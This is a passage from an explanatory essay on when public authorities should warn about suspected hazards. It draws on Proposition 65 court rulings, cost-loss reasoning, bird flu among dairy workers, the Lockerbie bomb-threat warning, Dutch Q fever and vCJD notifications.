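Under California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, IARC's classification of a substance as a carcinogen leads almost automatically to a warning. State officials must list the substances that IARC identifies as human or animal carcinogens, and may not reassess the science. Businesses with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to anything on the state's list of chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business can avoid the cancer warning by proving that a lifetime of exposure at the level in question would cause no more than one cancer in 100,000 people.

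In March 2015 a working group of 17 scientists convened by IARC put glyphosate, the main active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, in Group 2A. California listed it in 2017, and its manufacturer, Monsanto, and several farming groups sued under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them two to one in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023).

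The outcome of the case depended on a test from an earlier Supreme Court decision. Under that test, a government can require a company to state "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. For other information, the government has to meet a stricter standard by showing that the compelled statement directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

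The judges read "purely factual and uncontroversial" strictly. To be purely factual, a warning must be accurate both in each sentence and in the overall impression it leaves. Whether it is uncontroversial depends partly on the state of the science and partly on whether the company has to deliver a message at odds with its business. The majority said that scientists need not be unanimous, but that calling something carcinogenic is controversial without a strong scientific consensus. IARC was essentially alone in its view of glyphosate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), California's own experts and regulators from the European Union to Japan had all concluded that the weedkiller was unlikely to cause cancer.

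California went through five wordings, and the judges of the trial court or the appeals court rejected every one:

| What the label would have told buyers | Why the judges rejected it |
|---|---|
| California "knows" that glyphosate causes cancer | "Known" has a special legal meaning that buyers would miss |
| California law lists glyphosate as causing cancer | Essentially the same message |
| IARC has found a cancer hazard, and the EPA has tentatively found none | Suggests that the evidence is evenly balanced or favours IARC |
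| California "knows" this because of IARC's classification, and the EPA disagrees | Still has the misleading "known" |
| IARC rates glyphosate a probable carcinogen, the EPA and others disagree, and many factors affect "your potential risk" | Still implies that glyphosate is unsafe, and no agency had found a *risk* |

The trial judge had suggested something like the third wording at an earlier hearing. The state's lawyers turned it down because it would "dilute" the warning, then proposed a similar one after they lost.

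In dissent, Judge Mary Schroeder thought that all five sentences of the last wording were accurate, and that the majority had called it controversial because of the disagreement it disclosed. She pointed out that every product warning conflicts with the manufacturer's wish to sell more. She also recalled companies that had paid for studies to create doubt about their own products' dangers. The majority accepted that this worry might have some validity, but saw no sign that anyone had manufactured the dispute over glyphosate.

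Schroeder's objection is stronger for a newly suspected hazard than for glyphosate. Glyphosate is one of the most studied chemicals in the world, and most of the authorities that examined it disagreed with IARC. For a new hazard, there may be one worrying study and no rebuttal yet. The majority's reasoning would probably still block a compulsory warning, even if the label described the study carefully, because one study is not a strong consensus.

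Acrylamide was a harder case for industry to win. It forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods, and researchers discovered it in food only in 2002, twelve years after California had listed it as an industrial chemical. Two US agencies supported IARC's finding. The EPA called acrylamide likely to cause cancer in humans, and the National Toxicology Program reasonably anticipated that it would. California drafted a label that repeated the finding of one or more of these three bodies almost word for word.

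The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California also rejected that label in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025). Large doses of acrylamide cause cancer in mice and rats, but the experts disagreed about what this means for people who eat foods containing it, such as toast. An epidemiologist for the businesses had reviewed 62 studies of people's diets and found none showing that acrylamide in food raises the risk of cancer. A doctor for the state replied that such studies can hardly settle the question, because they would have to run for at least 30 years while people's diets kept changing. Another of the state's experts found associations with ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer in some of the newer studies. The judge considered the debate unresolved and found a one-sided label misleading even if every sentence in it was true.

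The state also argued that the label could not mislead, because foods below the no-significant-risk level of 0.2 micrograms a day were exempt. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the food-law professor Neal Fortin calculates that this is about the amount in a single French fry, so the exemption exempts very little. But the doctor's point about the 30 years is still awkward for the court's approach. If only studies of people can produce a consensus, and those studies take decades, a compulsory warning about a slow-acting hazard will come decades after the first good evidence from animals.

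California appealed on 2 June 2025, and National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 “Wrapped”* (2026) gives 3 February 2026 as the mediation date. Meanwhile, the same argument has succeeded against other warnings. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the warning for titanium dioxide in cosmetics, according to National Law Review's *Proposition 65* (2026). In June 2026 the state agreed to a judgment against its warning for diethanolamine (DEA), an ingredient of shampoos and lotions, but did not concede that the warning was unconstitutional.

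According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins Prop 65 Cancer Warnings For DEA In Cosmetics*, the industry argued that the DEA warning rested on a single study of a cancer-prone strain of mouse, and that a parallel study in rats had not found the same link. One positive study is roughly what OSHA's original rule required before a manufacturer had to tell workers about a chemical. The DEA judgment lets the state ask the court to lift its ban on requiring the warning if the science changes. The Mondaq article predicts that the ban will stop the private citizens who bring most Proposition 65 cases, but National Law Review notes that the order does not name them and that some are still pursuing claims.

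Two mobile phone warnings show what kind of compulsory wording can survive a court challenge. San Francisco required a factsheet stating that the World Health Organization had classified the phones' radio-frequency energy as a possible carcinogen, and the courts blocked it. Nearby Berkeley required a notice telling buyers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more of this energy than federal guidelines allow, and referring them to the manual. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit allowed the Berkeley notice, which restated an undisputed federal requirement and did not mention cancer. A city that wants its warning upheld therefore has reason to leave out the suspected illness, even though naming it would show buyers why the advice matters.

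All of this applies to warnings that a government requires someone else to give. The Ninth Circuit said that California could still publish its view of glyphosate on its own website or in an advertising campaign. The rulings therefore leave an authority that suspects a hazard free to name it in its own communications, but a state website is much easier to overlook than a label on the bottle.

### Lists with more than one tier

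Suppose, for the sake of comparison, that each of these rules covered the grey dust in the grinding hall:

| Rule | Who would name the hazard, and to whom | Would four coughs and sharp splinters be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard Communication Standard | The manufacturer, to employers and workers | No, not until somebody has done a study |
| Drug label | The company, mainly to doctors | Doubtful |
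| FDA signal list | The regulator, to anyone who looks | Probably |
| IARC's groups | An international agency, mainly to other agencies | Enough to justify a review, but probably only for Group 3 |
| Compulsory consumer warning | A business, to its customers | No |

The signal list can accept such weak evidence because a listing names a drug and a harm without making a finding about either. With a single threshold, all the hazards that meet it look equally certain, and the rest go unmentioned. An authority with a tiered list can publish a suspicion early, then move it up or down as evidence comes in without retracting anything. For example, IARC rated acrylamide a possible carcinogen in 1986 and raised it to a probable one in 1994.

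The drawback is that readers may miss the difference between the tiers. Proposition 65 is an extreme example, because the law removed the distinction before shoppers saw the product. IARC called glyphosate "probably" carcinogenic on limited human evidence, but the standard wording for a California label was that the state *knew* it caused cancer.

It is less clear than the judges assumed how often ordinary readers make the same mistake. The Ninth Circuit thought the danger of deception so evident that nobody needed to survey consumers, and it may have been right. But no experiment in either ruling compared what people understood from "known", "probably" and "possibly". An authority that prints the grade can at least put an estimate of the risk next to it, as IARC and JECFA did for aspartame. A factory inspector could likewise write "we suspect" and give the number of coughs.

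Even a well-designed set of tiers measures only how good the evidence is. A faint suspicion of a mild rash would fall in the same tier as an equally faint suspicion of a fatal brain disease. BSE would have ranked near the bottom of any of these scales in 1989, but it warranted a warning because the consequences would be severe if Southwood's working party was wrong.

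## Calculating whether naming the hazard is worth it

Weather forecasters weigh the probability of a harm against its size using a simple method called the cost-loss rule. With a few additions, the rule can help an authority choose between a specific and a generic warning.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection against a storm costs C, whether or not the storm arrives, and that a storm costs an unprotected person L. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't take it pays L with probability p, which averages out at pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is more than C, or in other words when

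p > C / L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article from the European weather centre ECMWF, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the probability of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his calls could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable lose patience when the false alarm rate is about 67%.

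The ratio C / L differs from person to person, so a single instruction cannot suit everyone. Say there is a 10% probability that the grey dust in the grinding hall is harmful, and that grinders can avoid it by moving to a worse-paid job in another hall. For a grinder of 20, who would otherwise breathe the dust for decades, the move might cost 2% of the loss it prevents. For a colleague two years from retirement, it might cost 50%. At a 10% probability of harm, the younger grinder should move and the older one should stay. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives a plain yes-or-no warning assumes one cost-loss ratio for everyone who hears it. Giving the probability instead lets people decide for themselves, using what they know about their own costs.

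"Wear your mask" has the same defect in a worse form. The older grinder cannot even tell that there is a decision to make.

### From taking precautions to naming the hazard

An authority choosing a message has to predict what people will do with each version and what they will think of the authority afterwards. The extension of the cost-loss rule below is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not an established method. It has five inputs, all of them averages per exposed person:

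| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L | Loss if the hazard is real | 100,000 |
| D | Extra share of that loss that naming the hazard prevents, compared with general advice | 0.42 |
| X | Added cost of precautions, worry and lost trade | 50 |
| R | Credibility lost if the authority names the hazard and it is not real | 100 |
| S | Credibility lost if the hazard is real and the authority left it unnamed | 500 |

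All the quantities except D are in money, and putting a money value on credibility is crude. D comes from two guesses about behaviour. The first is that with a specific warning, 60% of people act and prevent 80% of the harm they would have suffered, which would save 48% of the total loss. The second is that with general advice, 30% act and prevent 20%, which would save 6%. D is the difference, 42%.

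Naming the hazard costs X whatever the truth is. If the hazard is real, naming it also prevents LD of harm and saves S. If it is not real, naming it costs R. So naming is worthwhile when p(LD + S) is greater than X + (1 − p)R, and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (X + R) / (LD + S + R)

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability above which naming the hazard is expected to do more good than harm. If R and S are zero, the formula reduces to the cost-loss rule, with X as the cost and LD as the loss prevented. In the example, the threshold is 150 / 42,600, or about 0.35%, so the authority should name the hazard if the chance that it is real is greater than about 1 in 284.

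The answer depends heavily on D:

| What the name adds | D | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted precautions that work much better than general ones | 0.42 | 0.35% |
| Very little, because general precautions work almost as well | 0.05 | 2.7% |
| Nothing, because nobody can do anything with it | 0 | 25% |

The other inputs matter less as long as D is large. With D at 0.42, doubling X raises the threshold only to 0.47%, and doubling S hardly changes it. Officials who fear alarm would have to put the cost of worry and lost trade at more than 4,000 per person to raise the threshold to 10%. With D at zero, L has no effect, so the threshold is the same for a fatal disease as for a rash, and the choice depends entirely on worry, money and credibility.

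L is easy to misjudge because it is an average over everyone exposed. If a real hazard would harm one exposed person in a thousand, L is a thousandth of the harm to each victim. Tens of millions of people in Britain ate beef and BSE killed very few of them, so L for the average beef-eater turned out to be tiny, although nobody could have known that in 1989.

The formula also treats R as a fixed loss per mistake, which is doubtful for an authority that warns often. If it named every suspicion just above 0.35%, it would be wrong in about 283 cases out of 284. Roulston and Smith worked out how the ordinary cost-loss rule changes if false alarms make people stop responding. In their simplest case, precautions cost almost nothing, every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and the share of people who respond equals t, the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. If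 t is lower, the forecaster warns of more storms but fewer people respond. The loss prevented is proportional to t(1 − t²), which is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the standard rule would set t close to zero. The UK Met Office was using about 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

That match is weaker than it looks. Roulston and Smith chose how the response depends on t for convenience, and wrote that the real relationship was poorly understood. When they assumed that high-probability forecasts were rare, as they are for extreme weather, and that the public was quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut the average cost by less than 5%. Evidence on how real people respond to false alarms is mixed, as the tornado studies showed.

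### What makes people act on a warning

Since D matters most, the useful evidence is about how people respond when a warning names a hazard. In 1990 the disaster researchers Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen identified five kinds of content that make people more likely to protect themselves, essentially the five on PreventionWeb's list. They say people have to understand a warning, believe it, see that it applies to them and decide what to do. Along the way, people usually look for confirmation from neighbours, the news or other officials, which researchers call *milling*. FEMA recommends specific messages partly because they shorten this search.

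More recent experiments have focused on guidance. Sutton, Fischer and Wood, in *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, showed 273 students a tornado warning with or without instructions on how to take shelter. Students who saw the instructions understood the message better, found it easier to decide what to do, and were more confident that they could do it and that it would keep them safe. Fischer, Huntsman and colleagues, in *You Have to Send the Right Message*, repeated the test with 1,050 adults in Atlanta, Buffalo and Phoenix, using warnings about tornadoes, snow squalls and dust storms. Instructions in both the text and the picture helped for all three hazards, whether people had little or a lot of experience with such warnings.

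Every version in both experiments named the hazard, so the experiments measured the effect of adding guidance. D depends on the effect of adding a name to a warning that already gives guidance. The Sacramento experiment varied the name, but it used familiar hazards and measured understanding and attitudes. None of these experiments measured what people did in a real emergency, so the 60% and 30% in the worked example remain guesses. The experiments do suggest that a name without usable instructions is worth much less than the two together. A warning that says only "We suspect that the grey dust harms the lungs" may have a D close to zero.

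### Bird flu on dairy farms

We can test the value of naming a hazard against real behaviour on American dairy farms. H5N1, a bird flu virus that has occasionally infected people for decades, was found in US dairy cattle in March 2024. Officials already knew that it could make people ill, so the case has no bearing on how to estimate p. But they named the hazard and recommended precautions, including goggles, gloves, coveralls and a close-fitting respirator such as an N95 mask.

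Marshall, Drehoff and colleagues (2024), in *Personal Protective Equipment Use by Dairy Farmworkers*, interviewed 83 workers on three Colorado farms with infected herds. Those who had worked with sick cows reported what they wore in the week before the virus was detected on their farm and in the week after:

| Equipment | Week before (44 workers) | Week after (42 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 91% | 93% |
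| Eye protection | 64% | 76% |
| Coveralls | 30% | 40% |
| N95 or other respirator | 9% | 26% |
| Everything recommended | 2% | 5% |

Almost all the workers wore gloves anyway, so the news could increase glove use very little. It had more effect on equipment that people don't normally wear to milk a cow. Respirator use nearly tripled, but about three-quarters of the workers still didn't wear one.

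These figures make the worked example look optimistic. If respirators prevented 80% of the harm and nothing else changed, a rise of 17 percentage points in their use would give a D of about 0.14 and an action threshold of about 1%. If only the full set of equipment worked that well, D would be about 0.02 and the threshold nearly 6%. Even these estimates may overstate the effect of naming the hazard, because the state had also given all three farms free equipment before or just after the virus was detected. The farms had also volunteered, and the workers were recalling what they had worn about seven weeks earlier.

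Respirators are unpleasant in a hot, humid milking parlour, where milk and manure soon foul them. Mellis, Coyle and colleagues (2024) add in *Serologic Evidence of Recent Infection with Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5) Virus* that eye protection is difficult because workers need to see clearly around large animals in tight spaces. X should include these burdens, which the worker bears every shift.

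Mellis and colleagues also tested the blood of 115 dairy workers in Michigan and Colorado in the summer of 2024. Eight of them (7%) had antibodies showing a recent infection. All eight had cleaned the milking parlour, compared with 38% of the others. None of the eight had used a respirator, and three had worn goggles.

All eight workers with antibodies worked on farms with infected herds. One of the 69 workers who reported contact with infected cows had antibodies, compared with seven of the 46 who said they had no such contact or didn't know. That is what one would expect if knowing about the virus made people careful, but eight infections are very few, and the two groups may have done different jobs. Some warnings would also have come too late, because four of the eight recalled falling ill, typically about five days before anyone detected the virus in the herd.

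*Human Cases of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1)* (Zhu, Harriman and colleagues, 2025) describes 37 California dairy workers who caught the virus in late 2024. Most (78%) had used some protective equipment, and about half had used eye protection, but none specifically reported using a respirator. Workers can therefore follow some of the advice but omit the most important part, which here is the respirator.

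The name of the virus often seems not to have reached the people milking the cows, so we can't conclude that naming it failed. In focus groups held by the National Center for Farmworker Health in 2025 (NCFH, 2026), milking-parlour workers said that their employer had told them to be aware of a possible infection in the cows. The employer did not mention H5N1 or tell them that they could catch it. These workers therefore received a generic warning, whatever the national health agency had put on its website. None of the groups had heard from an employer how to protect themselves.

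People who know a hazard's name may still think the warning is meant for somebody else. In a 2025 survey of Americans who keep poultry at home, *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices Regarding Avian Influenza Among Owners of Backyard Flocks*, about 90% knew the recommended precautions, but 77% thought their own risk of infection was low, and they may well have been right.

By late November 2026 the US CDC had confirmed 75 human infections with H5 bird flu since 2024, including three deaths (Anews, *4 recent H5 bird flu cases in US, CDC says*, 2026). In May, when the count was 71, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) attributed 41 of the cases to dairy herds. A Washington state dairy worker with other health conditions was the most recent to die, on 1 November. The World Health Organization described this as the first human death linked to infected cattle, and rated the risk as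 low for the public and low to moderate for people exposed at work (Report, *Washington state records fatal bird flu case among dairy workers*, 2026). Nobody has found the virus spreading from person to person in the United States.

The United Farm Workers union believes that the official count is far too low. In a statement covered in CIDRAP's *Oregon logs its first H5N1 case in cows*, it said that workers with mild symptoms are reluctant to get tested, and that many fear disobeying an employer could lead to trouble with immigration officers. The union also said that employers were offering only goggles and gloves. In FOX 13 Seattle's *First bird flu death hits WA, dairy outbreak spreads*, it said that most workers had goggles and other equipment but needed training on the risk. In either case, a better-worded notice would have solved only part of the problem. A health department also sets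 X much too low if it counts the price of a test but not the fear of deportation.

The worker and the health department also face different losses, so they can disagree about whether a respirator is worth wearing even if they agree on every probability. Most infections have been mild, and half of the workers with antibodies did not remember being ill. To a healthy milker, the expected loss may not seem large enough to justify wearing a respirator all summer. Health officials also worry that the virus could change in an infected person and start to spread between people, and nearly all of that loss would fall on people other than the worker.

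### When nobody agrees on the probability

The factory inspector lacks a forecaster's track record and can only estimate p by judgment, and two competent doctors might give estimates that differ by a factor of ten. A critic could fairly say that comparing one guess with a ratio of several other guesses only makes guesswork look precise.

The inspector only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose the doctors' estimates run from 1% to 20%. If D is 0.42, the threshold is 0.35%, so the inspector can put up the notice whichever estimate is right. If D is zero, the threshold is 25%, so naming the hazard isn't worth it on any of the estimates. But if D is near 0.05, the threshold is 2.7%, and the decision depends on which doctors are right about the dust. Even then, finding out whether grinders would use a fitted respirator may be quicker than finding out whether the mineral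 causes disease.

British officials spent years insisting that the risk from BSE was remote. For a slaughterhouse worker next to a machine that sprayed brain tissue, a more useful question was whether a warning about the machine would have led anyone to cover his face or stop using it. If so, even a remote risk might have justified the warning.

This approach stops working when L is enormous. Raising L from 100,000 to a billion in the worked example lowers the threshold to about one in 2.8 million. Nobody can distinguish that probability from zero by judgement, so anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could demand a warning about it. An authority therefore needs an evidence threshold as well as an action threshold. It should start the calculation only when there is some minimum of evidence, such as a plausible mechanism or a few unexplained cases.

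### The right to know

Many people would say that the grinders are entitled to know what they may be breathing, even if they can do nothing about it. The calculation can account for part of this objection. D includes only the harm that naming the hazard prevents, but people also use information in other ways. A grinder who hears about the dust might see a doctor earlier, save more, or ask for higher pay. By 1918, North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, so they benefited from what they knew although it protected nobody's lungs. Benefits like these should be subtracted from X, which might make it negative.

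The rest of the objection does not fit the formula. S is the credibility an authority loses when people find out it kept quiet. If officials were certain that nobody would find out, S would be zero. With D also at zero, the threshold in the worked example would be 150%, so they would never name a hazard. Officials could then justify keeping a secret by how well they expected to keep it. Anyone who believes in a right to know will reject that reasoning, whatever numbers go into the formula.

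A right to know still has limits, since few people want to hear every faint suspicion an inspector has. It also doesn't always require a posted notice. When naming a hazard would be of no practical use, an authority can publish its suspicions where anyone interested can look them up, as the FDA does with its list of possible drug hazards. This causes little worry and hides nothing. But it works better for people with time to read and good English than for dairy workers, who have long shifts, few days off and often no interpreter, according to another NCFH report (2026). In November 2026, the union demanded "real information and usable PPE", as quoted in *Union warns bird flu cases undercounted in Washington* (Whiteside, 2026).

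## Deciding who is told, and when

An authority can warn a few people about a suspected hazard without telling everyone else. American officials did this in December 1988, two weeks before a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103, and the anger that followed led to a law about who may receive a warning.

### The Helsinki warning

On 5 December 1988 a man telephoned the US embassy in Helsinki and said that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration could not tell whether to believe him, but it sent airlines a security bulletin about the call. The bulletin, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Text of State Dept. Warning About Possible Bomb Threat*, was unclassified but marked "For official use only". It restricted the information to airline and airport security staff.

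The State Department forwarded the bulletin to its embassies in Europe and beyond. By a conservative estimate, thousands of government employees saw it, according to the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which investigated the bombing. Diplomats in Moscow normally flew home on Pan Am through Frankfurt. One of them, Raymond Smith, later told the commission that he would have wanted his own family to know about the threat, and had asked himself what right he had to use the information without sharing it. The embassy cabled the FAA that it planned to post a notice. It got no reply and posted the notice on 14 December. The notice gave the airline, route and dates, said the threat was unconfirmed, and left travel plans to each reader's discretion. Most of the 2,000 or so Americans in Moscow could have seen it, including journalists, none of whom published a story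 about it in the following week.

On 21 December a bomb blew up Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The flight had begun in Frankfurt. The next morning an American television crew asked to film the notice in the embassy cafeteria. Richard Gilbert, the embassy's press attaché, agreed, and within hours reporters around the world were asking what the embassy had known. Many people concluded that the government had warned its own staff and let the other passengers die.

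Finnish police had decided by 10 December that the caller was not credible, and every government that later investigated found no connection between the call and the bombing. The commission found only one person who had changed plans because of the warning, a contractor who moved from a flight on 16 December to one on the 18th. Flight 103 was carrying 31 US government employees.

Senior US officials had immediately accepted the Finnish police's conclusion that the call was a hoax, but they did not tell the FAA because they feared that airlines would see it as a reason to relax. The Moscow embassy therefore posted its notice four days after the police dismissed the threat, and the staff responsible did not learn of the hoax until the following April.

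A different warning would have been more useful. That autumn West German police found a radio-cassette player rigged as a bomb in a terrorist's car, and on 18 November the FAA sent airlines a detailed description of it. The bomb on Flight 103 was also in a radio-cassette player. Pan Am had no set procedure in Frankfurt for passing such bulletins to its security staff, who might find them in a drop box days later. The man X-raying transferred bags on 21 December had started work in November and received less than two days' training. He was one of the few people in a position to look for such a bomb, but it is unclear whether anyone had told him about the radio. He might have missed it anyway, since the bulletin warned that X-rays would probably not reveal the device.

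### The no double standard rule

In 1988 the US government's policy was to alert the people who could stop an attack, but not the public. "We get dozens of threats each day," an official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Policy*), and publicising them all would have brought business to a halt. The FAA counted 6,322 bomb threats against US aircraft between 1980 and 1989, and none led to a real bomb.

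That record is less reassuring to a passenger than to an official. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, finding no bombs in 6,322 threats means only that the chance of a threat being real is probably below about 1 in 2,100. Suppose changing flights costs $200 and the passenger values staying alive at $10 million. By the cost-loss rule, changing flights is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 50,000, and ten years without a bomb are not enough to show that it is lower. But if officials publicised every threat, passengers would soon stop reading the notices, and hoaxers would have a reason to make more calls.

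Passengers do respond to a warning about one particular flight. In December 1989, news leaked of an anonymous threat to a Northwest Airlines flight from Paris to Detroit, and the airline let the 130 or so people with reservations switch without charge. Only a small fraction of those booked took the flight, which landed safely. The threat was public and came a year after Lockerbie, which probably explains why these passengers were more cautious than the Americans in Moscow.

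The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism recommended telling passengers about a threat if it was credible, they could use the information to reduce their risk, and nobody could be sure of stopping the attack. Its example was a credible plot to bomb one of an airline's roughly 50 flights from Madrid to New York in the coming month, with an explosive that X-rays might miss. Cancelling all of them would be excessive, and extra searches might fail, so passengers should decide for themselves. A more detailed threat might not need a public warning, because police could arrest the bomber or the airline could cancel the flight.

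The commission was firmer about selective warnings, seeing "no middle ground" between informing only those with a professional need to know and informing everyone. Congress put this into law in November 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Information about threats to civil aviation*, officials deciding whether to warn the public must consider, among other things, how specific and credible the threat is, whether they can counter it, and whether passengers could protect themselves. They may tell selected travellers about a threat only if it applies to those travellers alone.

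The law covers only civil aviation, but the State Department chose to apply the same principle to other dangers abroad. Its staff manual, *Consular Information Program* (2012), calls this the "no double standard" policy. If an embassy warns its employees about a danger that could also affect private citizens, it should give those citizens the same or similar information. The policy has two main exceptions. People investigating or countering a threat can know about it before anyone else, and an embassy can warn a single person or company privately if nobody else is likely to be in danger.

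### How the rule can lead to vague warnings

Suppose an embassy has secret intelligence about an attack on hotels in one city. To warn its own staff, it needs wording that it can also give to every tourist, so it must remove the secret details. The manual also discourages naming individual hotels, because the attackers might switch to another one where people feel safe. What remains may be little more than advice that Americans in the region should be careful. Alternatively, the embassy can satisfy the rule by telling nobody outside the investigation.

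The manual makes it hard for embassies to publish a suspicion and label it as one. It tells them to avoid the word "unconfirmed", on the grounds that they should not pass on unconfirmed reports at all. The Moscow notice, which made clear how little anyone knew, would not have met this standard.

In October 2010 the State Department issued a travel alert for all of Europe because of possible terrorist attacks. In a call with reporters, transcribed in San Diego Jewish World's *U.S. State Department explains its travel alert for Europe*, Under Secretary Patrick Kennedy advised Americans to move away from unattended packages, avoid luggage tags that identified them as American, and register with an embassy. He named no places to avoid, and one reporter asked why the department needed an alert to tell people to use common sense. The terrorism expert Bruce Hoffman complained that the alert seemed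 to say only that the world was dangerous.

Daniel Benjamin, the department's counterterrorism coordinator, replied in PBS NewsHour's *Ambassador* that officials would have been more specific if they could, and that the law required them to issue the alert. Arkedis (2010), in *Explaining the Europe Terror Alert*, also attributed the alert to the no double standard policy. But the U.S. Department of State says no statute mandates its travel information programme. The policy may have led officials to publish a vague suspicion they would otherwise have kept to themselves, but it wasn't necessarily why the suspicion was vague. According to Arkedis, officials believed their source but didn't know when or where an attack would happen, or whether the plotters could carry it out.

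The broadest of these messages is the Worldwide Caution. The department issued one in July 2026, during fighting between the United States and Iran. *US issues worldwide travel caution over Middle East tensions* (Demir, 2026) reported that it told Americans everywhere to exercise increased caution. *US issues worldwide travel warning* (Phillips, 2026) listed similar alerts in March 2026, in the summer of 2025 and after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The July alert, the fourth of these, identified groups supportive of Iran as a possible source of attacks, but the possible targets were places associated with Americans anywhere in the world, so an American living in Lisbon would have had trouble working out what to do differently.

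### Q fever and the missing addresses

A health authority can name a disease and still withhold the detail that people need most. Q fever is a bacterial infection that people catch from goats, sheep and cattle. It usually resembles flu but can cause pneumonia, and in 1–5% of cases it becomes a chronic infection that often damages the heart. A large outbreak began in the Netherlands in 2007, mainly among people living within 5 km of dairy goat farms where infected goats were miscarrying. *Q fever in the Netherlands* reports 168 human cases in 2007, 1,000 in 2008 and 2,357 in 2009. *Modeling latent spatio-temporal disease incidence using penalized composite link models* reports slightly different yearly figures and a total of 3,806 cases up to July 2010.

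The authorities did not tell the public which farms had the infection. In July 2009 Marianne Thieme, an MP for the Party for the Animals, asked ministers to publish the locations so that pregnant women and elderly people could find out whether they lived in a risk area. She also asked whether, if farmers' privacy was the obstacle, ministers thought it deserved more protection than public health (Thieme, 2009, *Vragen van het lid Thieme*). She later proposed a motion in the Dutch lower house calling on the government to name the infected farms as soon as possible. The government began publishing addresses at the end of 2009, when it also decided to cull pregnant goats on infected farms.

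In May 2008 a local health service noticed a cluster of cases in a town of 88,000 people. *The use of a geographic information system* compared where the patients lived and found that the risk within 2 km of a nearby infected goat farm was about 31 times the risk beyond 5 km. The health service could make this comparison only because the animal health service had already told it about the farm.

The official evaluation, Evaluatiecommissie Q-koorts' *Van verwerping tot verheffing* (2010), concluded that the government had intervened too late, and it treated farmers' privacy as one of the problems in detecting the outbreak. In 2012, the national ombudsman similarly found that officials had waited too long for conclusive proof. *Observaties naar aanleiding van de beheersing van zoönosen*, a later review, credits the evaluation with improving early warning of animal diseases. But the government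 did not adopt the evaluation's recommendation to give the health ministry the final say in such outbreaks.

It is hard to say how many infections a public list of farms would have prevented. The bacteria can travel on the wind, and a family living a kilometre from an infected farm could not easily avoid inhaling them. Vaccinating and culling goats did not require informing the neighbours. A list would have been more useful to a pregnant woman deciding whether to stay with relatives, or to a family doctor puzzled by a case of pneumonia. Officials could also have given the list to doctors much sooner, without making it public.

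The farmers had an interest in secrecy, but that interest weakened over time. More than twelve years after the infections, one of them was still trying to stop the release of his address under the freedom of information law. The country's highest administrative court ruled that openness outweighed his privacy and business interests, according to Stal en Akker's *Adres Brabantse geitenhouder toch op Q-koortslijst*.

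### Telling people about a risk they cannot reduce

British health officials faced a harder decision about variant CJD, the human disease caused by BSE. From 1997, researchers traced people who had received blood from donors who later developed the disease. They did not tell the recipients, because nobody knew whether blood could transmit the disease, no test could show who was infected, and there was no treatment. Telling the recipients could not have protected them, but it could have stopped them from infecting others by giving blood.

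In December 2003 the government announced that a patient had probably died of variant CJD caught from a transfusion. Officials then informed the other surviving recipients. In September 2004 several thousand people with haemophilia and other bleeding disorders learned that they might have been exposed through clotting products made from British plasma. Hospitals also notified some patients whose surgeons had operated with instruments used earlier on people who turned out to have CJD or to be at risk of it. All of them were asked not to donate blood, tissue or organs, and to tell doctors and dentists about the risk before treatment.

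Many people with haemophilia had already caught HIV or hepatitis C from earlier blood products, and witnesses at the Infected Blood Inquiry described the letter about CJD as yet another blow. Some said that hospitals had put them last on the operating list or delayed their endoscopies, and that dentists had been reluctant to treat them. Others were angry that doctors had not told them sooner. People who give evidence to an inquiry have probably had worse experiences than most, but their complaints suggest that more of the harm came from how clinics treated patients afterwards than from the information itself.

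Transfusions did turn out to spread variant CJD, infecting at least four people. Doctors have found one probable infection among people with bleeding disorders, in a man who had no symptoms and died of something else, and they know of none caused by surgery. A patient who spent 20 years worrying about a letter might therefore reasonably wish it had never come. But without the letters, surgeons would not have known which instruments to take out of use, and later patients could not have consented to the risk of being operated on with them.

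### Why silence is sometimes believable

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that an informed party will usually have to disclose everything it knows, because people treat silence as bad news. Their examples were sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the argument also fits an authority that wants to keep people calm.

Suppose a study measures a danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every result equally likely. The authority can publish the study or keep it secret, but it cannot fake the result. If people infer nothing from silence, they will assume the average, 0.5. An authority with a result of 0.3 will therefore publish it to reassure them. Once people know this, silence can only mean a result above 0.5, so they assume the average of those, 0.75. The authority will then publish a result of 0.6 as well. The process continues until the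 authority keeps only the worst possible result secret, and people can then infer that result from its silence.

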